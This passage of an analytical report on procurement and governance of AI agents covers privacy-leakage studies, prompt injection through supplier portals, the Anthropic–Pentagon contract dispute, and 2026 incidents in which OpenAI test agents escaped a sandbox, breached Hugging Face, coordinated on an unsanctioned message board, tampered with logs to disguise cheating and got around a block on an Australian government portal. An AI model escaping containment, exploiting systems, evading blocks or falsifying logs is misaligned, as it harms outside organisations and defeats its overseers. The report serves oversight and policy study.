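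For a buyer, how violations build up matters most. When GPT-5 did a single task once, it revealed 0.1 per cent of the facts it should have withheld. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6 per cent, and with five attempts at each task it reached 25.1 per cent. As with booking errors, a short demonstration would probably miss leaks that are so rare in a single task.

The test has some weaknesses. GPT-5 was one of the models tested and also decided which facts were appropriate for each task, so the test may have favoured it. The researchers had it judge as three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and counted a fact only if all three agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that much of the published data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels are probably deliberate, since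 on average about 56 of a person's 147 facts had no agreed label for a given task. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they only wrote messages, without using tools.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents more like the council's. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), they gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks involving email, calendars, databases and files, and nobody attacked the agents. In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every requirement for correct work in all ten attempts but broke at least one data-handling rule each time.

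Each institute ran all 12 tasks in a test environment it had built itself. Between 15 and 58 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, task set and institute. The agents met at least 80 per cent of the individual safety requirements in every group of runs, so most failures were partial. The researchers left out any safety requirement that an agent never had the chance to break, because an agent that fails to send an email, for example, cannot leak anything in it.

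A simulated test can show that an agent leaks without any attacker, and it can compare models under the same conditions, but its percentages partly reflect the simulation's design. One model, for example, was fully correct and safe in 58 per cent of Singapore's runs of six tasks, but in only 35 per cent of Korea's runs of the same tasks. The council would have to test its own agent on its own tasks to learn how often the agent leaks.

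Researchers disagree about whether protecting privacy has to make agents less useful. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to be more careful, it left out necessary facts along with the inappropriate ones. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports a better result for 15 agents that operate computer applications. Twelve of them leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, but mitigations cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and raised usefulness by 16 to 23. The study searched for its scenarios with the help of three other agents, so the leakage rate before mitigation is not an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary office work. Still, the improvement suggests that integrators can reduce leakage without retraining a model.

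In *AgentCIScope* (October 2026), running each task five times raised leakage by 4 to 19 percentage points, which supports the point about repetition. The paper also found much weaker protection for contextual details, such as what a person likes, than for explicit identifiers like credit card numbers. A remark about Monday mornings looks more like a preference than a card number, so the council should not assume that an agent will treat it as sensitive.

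Good privacy test results for a developer's model may not hold for the integrator's version. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) to be more helpful can lead it to bring up stored details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A council could ask whether the integrator has fine-tuned the model and, if so, repeat the privacy tests.

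### Whether the system is live

When Baek and colleagues reviewed the runs, they also found "simulation-aware behavior", meaning that an agent acted as if it had recognised a test. Agents have few reliable clues about whether they are in a test. A test is useful only if it resembles real use, so a test calendar accepts the same commands as a live one and returns the same kind of reply. The two institutes disguised local domain names and file paths for the same reason.

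Most of the tools in the study were local copies, but some tasks used a messaging tool connected to a real Slack workspace, where people could see what the agent posted. An agent that noticed the copies and concluded that nothing was real would have been wrong about Slack.

If the council's agent mistook the hospital's live calendar for a test, it might invent a phone number to fill a required field, or delete an entry to see whether deletion works. Ward staff would then act on the altered calendar. Conversely, an agent that mistook the supplier's training portal for the live one might enter a real resident's address where outside software developers could read it.

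Telling the agent which system is live helps only if the agent can trust whoever tells it. Anyone who can write in the portal could add "this is a test, so ignore the usual limits". Separate logins are safer. If the supplier issues a login that works only on its training portal, an agent using it cannot alter a real booking, whatever the model has inferred. To test for the problem directly, Reid and colleagues suggest changing only the statement that the agent is under evaluation or in production, and comparing how it behaves.

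An agent may also not notice that it has left the systems its owner governs. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this with an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw. The company planted instructions that made the agent set up a new chat connection, and the agent then accepted and answered an attacker's messages over Telegram. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's connections to a fixed list of services and having it read any address supplied by a counterparty as text, without connecting to it.

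### The case for sharing more context

If missing context causes these errors, supplying it seems the natural remedy. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, argues that an agent's decisions depend less on the original instruction than on everything the surrounding software gives the model at each step. One of her criteria for good context is sufficiency, and the council's agent had too little context when it wrote to the calendar. With the officer's condition still in its context and access to the ward's discharge status, it could have entered "provisional" instead of "confirmed".

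However, context that helps at one step can do harm at a later one. Vishnyakova gives the example of a long reply from a banking system, which an agent carries into later steps where it is irrelevant. She therefore also lists isolation among her criteria. The CIMemories experiment measured part of this harm. For five of the invented people, the researchers kept the necessary facts fixed and gradually added facts that the model should not share. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same. This result counts against connecting an agent to the hospital's whole record in case something proves useful. It does not count against telling the agent about the ward, because the added facts were irrelevant by design.

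Giving an agent more context also increases what an attacker can extract from it. Vishnyakova concludes that "whoever controls the agent's context controls its behavior", and this applies equally to attackers. Somebody with access to the supplier's portal could hide an instruction in a booking note. The instruction can expose only one address if that is all the agent holds, but it can expose the hospital's discharge list if the agent holds that too. Reid and colleagues describe planted instructions that make each agent pass them on to the next, so a wider sharing network also lets an attack spread further.

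Sharing data can be wrong even if the agent never leaks it or obeys an attacker. The hospital records discharge dates to plan treatment. The council would use them to schedule fitters, and the supplier might use them to forecast demand or to advertise equipment to people who have just come home. Each use is further from the reason the patient gave the information. Improving the model doesn't solve this, because the decision to share is itself the breach.

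These objections apply much more strongly to records about people than to rules. A definition of "deadline" or a label marking a system as live reveals almost nothing about anyone, so organisations can share them freely. A spending limit is harder to classify because the purchasing agent needs the current figure, but a seller who learned that the limit was $10,000 would have little reason to accept less. The company should let its own agent look up the limit and tell the seller only that the agent may buy at the price under discussion. Reid and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs that could similarly certify that a buyer has enough funds without revealing the balance.

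### Isolation, placeholders and governed stores

Per-counterparty isolation gives the agent a separate working context for each organisation it deals with. The council's agent would see the address and the type of rail while using the portal, and only the appointment while using the calendar. An instruction planted in the portal could not then reach hospital data. As well as final outputs, the separation has to cover stored memory and messages between agents, because *PiSAs* (2026) identifies both as ways one user's information reaches another. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary between audiences that does not depend on which model an organisation uses.

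Isolation protects the resident's data but risks losing part of a message's meaning. Some information has to pass between the separate contexts because the council bought the agent to connect these organisations. If the integrator's design passes on the time of the visit but leaves out the condition about the ward, it repeats the original error.

Placeholder tokens hide the real values from the model. It writes a booking that contains a label such as RESIDENT_ADDRESS, and a separate program checks that the recipient may have the address before inserting it. A planted instruction could make the model send the label to the wrong place, but the program would not fill it in. This works well for names, addresses and account numbers, but less well for a sentence in an email, because somebody must first recognise that the sentence contains a sensitive fact. According to *AgentCIScope*, agents already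 protect explicit identifiers relatively well, so placeholders work best where they are least needed. They can also hinder the work. For example, a model given only a label cannot check whether an address is outside the fitter's area.

Neither method hides what an agent does. *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, by researchers at the browser company Brave, points out that the sites an agent visits can observe its searches and clicks. An agent that searches the portal for shower seats and bed rails reveals something about the resident's health even if it never gives her name, and it may reveal her address when it places the order.

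A governed context store controls what an agent reads rather than what it passes on. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a procurement agent that approved a vendor using a risk threshold that the organisation had already replaced. The old and new policies were in the same search index, and no record showed which one the agent had used. In the paper's system, a named person approves each document before agents can read it. The software links successive versions with cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal later changes, and logs which version the agent received.

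The lead author works for PromptOwl, a company in this field, and the team tested its own design. In a trial of 30 questions with outdated documents mixed in, agents using the store answered 97 per cent acceptably, against 90 to 93 per cent with ordinary keyword search, a difference of one or two answers. The store also used about a third as much input text, a clearer advantage. In a second trial, both the store and keyword search returned the same documents every time a query was repeated.

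ContextNest does not determine whether an agent may act, and it leaves sharing between different organisations' stores to future work. It could have given the purchasing agent the corrected limit if the agent had checked again before accepting the offer.

| Remedy | Authority | Meaning | Duties attached to data | Live or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller shared context | Helps if the agent rereads its limits before acting | Helps | Makes breaches more likely | Helps if the system's owner supplies a trusted label |
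| Isolation per counterparty | Limits what a planted request can reach | Can drop a condition | Helps | No effect |
| Placeholder tokens | No effect on spending limits | No effect | Help with names and numbers, less with free text | No effect |
| Governed context store | Supplies the current policy but does not enforce it | Can hold one organisation's definitions | Limits what the agent reads | No effect |

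The council could combine isolation with minimal sharing. Its agent would send the hospital only the time of the visit, a reference number, and the status "provisional until the ward confirms discharge". This would pass on the officer's condition without the email, the resident's medical history or the supplier's prices. The hospital would have to add that status to its calendar, and ward staff would have to learn what it means, but the council's contract with the integrator cannot require either.

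## Can a contract govern a model once it is deployed in other organisations' systems?

The council's contract cannot bind the hospital, which never signed it. A contract may also do little to control an organisation that accepted its terms but runs the model where the supplier cannot see it. The US military's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a well-documented example. The dispute is more about control over how people use a model than about an agent acting on its own, but it matters for agents too because developers would limit them with the same kinds of contract terms and technical controls.

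### Two routes into military systems

Anthropic supplied the Department of War (the Pentagon) by two routes. In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. Separately, Claude ran on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software product, with Palantir as the integrator and the military as the deployer. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes both arrangements and cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets through Maven in the US campaign in Iran.

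The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms that Anthropic's partners ran. Those partners agreed to a usage policy that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

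Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means, and the court called it "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic would therefore have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Once a model was deployed, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company would have had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would have tested before use.

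### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman reports that they had 180 days to do it. Hegseth also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

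The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected officials and their commanders, not suppliers, answer for military operations, and that a commander needs to know before an operation starts that the tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's executives had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders could accept that in combat. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never "hold any veto power" over the department.

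In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the same case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backs the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI taking the business while keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the military uncertain about what it can rely on.

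Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a limit set by current law would permit too much. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

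The argument from reliability is the stronger of the two, because a developer has tested its model and probably knows more than a buyer about how it fails. The argument about surveillance concerns what the law should permit, and a company has no special authority to settle that for the public. However, both sides can tell more easily when somebody has broken an explicit prohibition than when somebody has broken a clause that refers to the law.

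### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the department exclude a source from sensitive procurements. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

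Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close here".

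Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the published language allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and intelligence. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stand today. After protests from users and from staff at OpenAI and Google, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment on 2 March. It bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

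OpenAI defends the deal mainly on technical grounds. It says that it runs the model only in the cloud and controls access through what it calls a safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check requests and outputs for prohibited uses. OpenAI says it can update these classifiers and verify for itself that nobody has crossed its limits. Staff with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI has not published the full agreement, so outsiders have only the company's description of it.

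| | Anthropic, before the designation | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Explicit prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | References to current law and policy, and a prohibition on intentional domestic surveillance |
| Where the model runs | Systems that the department, its contractors and cloud providers operate | A cloud deployment to which OpenAI controls access |
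| What the supplier can see | No prompts and no risk scores | Enough to verify that its limits hold |
| Power to block a request | Only through refusals trained into the model | Classifiers that OpenAI can update |

Michael justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. That worry fits OpenAI's account of its own deployment better than it fits Claude Gov. In March, Tillipman thought the government had accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier switching off a model during an operation. Evidence that emerged in court over the following months makes this explanation harder to accept. She also gives a likelier reason, which is that OpenAI's wording leaves the government to interpret the limits.

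### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, the California district court ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. It also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court left the department free to choose another supplier.

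The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part.

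The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. This is hard to reconcile with the undisputed evidence in California that any change required a new model, which the department would test first. The judges may have been concerned about more than updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented, arguing that this statute also requires malicious intent.

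One designation is therefore under a permanent injunction while the other remains in force. According to Mondaq, contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, citing its reversal of rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

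Neither court had to decide whether the department had broken the usage policy or whether Anthropic could have enforced it. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that, after the appeals ruling, the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A supplier negotiating limits on use would have to weigh the risk of exclusion, which makes those limits harder to obtain.

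### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman argues that the United States has come to govern military AI through agreements with individual suppliers, and that such agreements cannot govern it adequately. An agreement binds only the parties that sign it. If one developer refuses a use, the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, and Altman told his staff he expected at least one rival to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. A statute on surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

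The relevant rights may also be spread across several contracts. When the military uses Claude through Palantir's product, Anthropic's agreement with Palantir may matter more than its agreement with the Pentagon. In the court record, for example, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He said Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor" clearly permitted that use, so he was relying on terms Anthropic had agreed with another company. Amodei had already confirmed to the department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

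The organisation that operates the model is the first to interpret the contract's terms. Suppose an analyst asks OpenAI's model to map the contacts of a foreign suspect, and the result includes profiles of 40 Americans. The department could say that it had not *intentionally* carried out domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or requires special handling for them. A supplier that disagreed would have to object after the analyst had read the profiles.

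How a contract could govern a deployed model depends on the type of agreement. Contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, come with standard clauses and a statutory process for disputes. An agency can also make an "other transaction", an agreement outside that rulebook whose terms the parties negotiate themselves. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's July 2025 agreement as an other transaction. OpenAI has not disclosed which type it signed.

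| | Ordinary federal contract | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for disputes | The Contract Disputes Act applies | The Act does not apply, though the parties may copy its procedures |
| Work during a dispute | The supplier must usually carry on | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Usual remedy | Money, after the event | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Termination | The government may end the contract for its own convenience | Whatever the agreement provides |

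An "other transaction" agreement could in principle protect a supplier better than an ordinary contract. The parties could agree, for example, that an independent expert with a security clearance will rule on a disputed use within 48 hours. But the Pentagon's response to Anthropic suggests that few suppliers would have the bargaining power to get that term.

Termination is a poor substitute because it does not correct what the customer has already done with the tool, and it may not even withdraw the tool. Tillipman cites a report that the administration would use its legal powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Trump's order also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. The court found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, a technical obstacle that Tillipman did not discuss. Anthropic could end its contract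 and refuse to supply new models, but it would have depended on the department and its contractors to remove the copies they had.

Removing Anthropic's products was slow even when the customer wanted them gone. The Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access to Claude at once, but the Department of War gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. An agency can block a website in minutes, but a contractor that has built a model into its own software must first find every place the software uses it.

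Tillipman's account probably understates what contract terms can do. The Pentagon would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove two prohibitions from a usage policy that had no effect. Officials often comply with terms that nobody can force them to obey, because a breach could lead to a lawsuit or press coverage. A contractor such as Palantir also has reason to comply because it wants to keep its supplier. The terms are weakest when a determined customer disputes their meaning and the supplier cannot see how the model is used.

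She would prefer that Congress and the courts answer these questions. Public law has similar weaknesses here, because the government is also the first to interpret statutes, and secrecy can hide a breach from outsiders. But Congress and the courts can demand records that a supplier has no right to see. Legislation is slow, though, and while Congress deliberates, a contract may be the only written limit that directly addresses a new use.

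### Technical safeguards

A classifier can stop a prohibited request before the model answers it, which no contract term can do. Tillipman accepts that OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement. How well the classifier works depends on the information available to it. It could recognise a request to compile a list of named citizens who attended a protest, but it would be much less reliable on a request to match two lists of phone numbers. That could be a lawful search for a foreign agent or unlawful surveillance, depending on whose numbers they are and what authority the analyst has. This information is in the department's records. OpenAI could ask the department to attach a case number or a legal authority to each request, but it would have to trust what the department entered.

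A supplier can operate classifiers only where it controls the deployment, and Anthropic had no such control once it handed its models over. Refusals trained into a model stay in it on any system, but they are imprecise. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. The court did not say what the refused prompts were about, but if they concerned biology, the episode shows that a safeguard against the misuse of biology can obstruct a public health agency.

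The published terms of OpenAI's agreement do not settle whether the contract or a safeguard prevails when the safeguard blocks something the contract allows. Hegseth's instruction to use models without usage constraints suggests that the department would expect the contract to prevail. Altman told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that view, keeping the safeguard depends on the government continuing to need OpenAI's models.

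The D.C. Circuit's decision increases the pressure on suppliers to remove such safeguards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. By that reasoning, a safeguard that blocks a lawful request can become evidence that its supplier is a security risk. A company could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which requests its system will block, testing this with the customer and providing a quick way to correct mistakes. The department would then know before an operation what the model would refuse, which would address part of its complaint about unpredictability. These steps would not satisfy an official who objects to any supplier-imposed limit on lawful use.

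### The civilian version

GSA considered similar terms for civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*. Tillipman adds that the draft would have barred systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a contractor's discretionary policies.

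GSA revised the draft in June and issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* describes a narrower clause that applies only where a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists duties to protect data, report incidents and allow human oversight, but does not mention the licence or the rule on refusals. This is weak evidence that GSA dropped them, since a news summary can omit terms.

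Some of the duties suit agents well. If a system takes agentic steps, the contractor must give the government a summary of the steps it records, through both the user interface and an audit trail that other software can read. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. An official could discover that an agent had used an unexpected system. But the summary, like the logs in the council's audit, would not show what another organisation did as a result.

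The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may be responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even when it does not control the underlying model. Such an integrator may depend on the developer to report model changes and security incidents, so it needs a second contract that requires the developer to do so. A large contractor can probably negotiate one, but a small software company that buys access to a model on standard terms may have to accept the federal duty without any matching promise from the developer.

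The clause answers one of Tillipman's complaints, because it is a public text that applies across GSA's purchases, and GSA took comments on the June version. Formal rulemaking is still to come. But most of the duties fall on contractors, and the clause mainly helps the government control its suppliers. It offers little to a developer that wants to restrict what an agency does with a model.

### Ordinary buyers

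Unlike the Pentagon, a local council cannot compel a developer to supply a model or bar other companies from dealing with that developer. The developer usually writes the usage policy and can cut off a customer that breaks it. The greater danger for a council is therefore that the developer blocks legitimate work or withdraws the model while residents are waiting for rails. The council should ask for notice, a named contact who can correct mistaken refusals, and enough time to move to another model.

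Technical limits are also easier to apply to the council's agent because the model runs on the developer's cloud. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. This control requires the developer to process the council's data. If the council ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it would keep more of its data private, but the developer would have about as little control as Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

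Layered contracts affect the council almost as much as the Pentagon. The council has a contract with the integrator, which has a separate contract with the developer. If the developer changes its usage policy to prohibit handling medical information, the agent may stop processing discharge emails even though the council's contract has not changed. The council should ask to see the developer's terms before it signs, and require the integrator to report any change to them as soon as it hears of one.

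## What did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about agents outside their approved environment?

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' systems without permission. The two incidents with detailed public records are a July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and a June intrusion into an Australian government website. No customer had bought these agents, so the incidents show how well developers contain their own agents and how soon they tell outsiders. They are only indirectly relevant to procurement. Human attackers carried out an August 2025 theft that did involve a commercial product.

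### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had disabled some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems.

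The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and then searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test. They entered with credentials they had found exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customer accounts at other online services. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

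OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its manufacturer about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

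Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, but says its incident-response leaders did not know at the time how significant the messages between agents were.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not say which model was behind them when it published its disclosure. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether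 the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies found the connection only by comparing records. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate an evaluation run, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

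Like the hospital in the council example, Hugging Face had a detailed record of what had happened on its systems but no record of who had sent the agents or why. OpenAI was fairly easy to find because it was investigating at the same time and was willing to talk. A smaller developer with weaker monitoring might never have noticed the stolen credentials in its files.

By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI also plans to tell affected outsiders, but only "where appropriate" and with no deadline.

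Two staff members from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises independently investigating the agents' behavior (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Greenblatt's summary (2026, same title) says about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents tried to tamper with logs to make cheating look like success.

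But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June and the decisions about notifying Hugging Face. So the evidence on how the agents behaved is stronger than the evidence on how OpenAI responded, for which outsiders depend mainly on the company's own report.

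### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian incident began with a less hazardous assignment, an internal evaluation in which OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

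The agent was allowed to read what the portal published. When the portal blocked its access to other material, the agent exploited a weakness to get around the block, and it retrieved both public and non-public files early on 19 June, Australian time. It also created a small test file on the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor.

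Other agencies may also have been affected, but the full extent is unclear. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists the Institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department as unconfirmed possibilities. A later news report, reposted by HeadTopics as *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, says the agent accessed three government websites.

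Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it nearly two months later while searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address Services Australia provides for the public to report security weaknesses. The email described a vulnerability, explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

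The government then lost more time. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the mailbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The mailbox suited outside researchers reporting possible flaws, but it was a poor way to tell a government that somebody had already used a flaw to enter its systems. If OpenAI had phoned a senior official, the government would probably have saved several days, but most of the delay came before the email.

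Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion. The review has not given the public an answer. On 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations but withheld the findings. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report described Australia's existing cyber protections as really good.

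In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, they acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify. This discretion matters because Services Australia had no record that would have led it to ask about the Medicare portal, so a company that said nothing might never have been found out.

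The reforms are still proposals, although some headlines suggest they are further along. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the government should "consider" it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies, and an option to make it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics, Australian federal police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because they had received no formal report of a crime.

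### Tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

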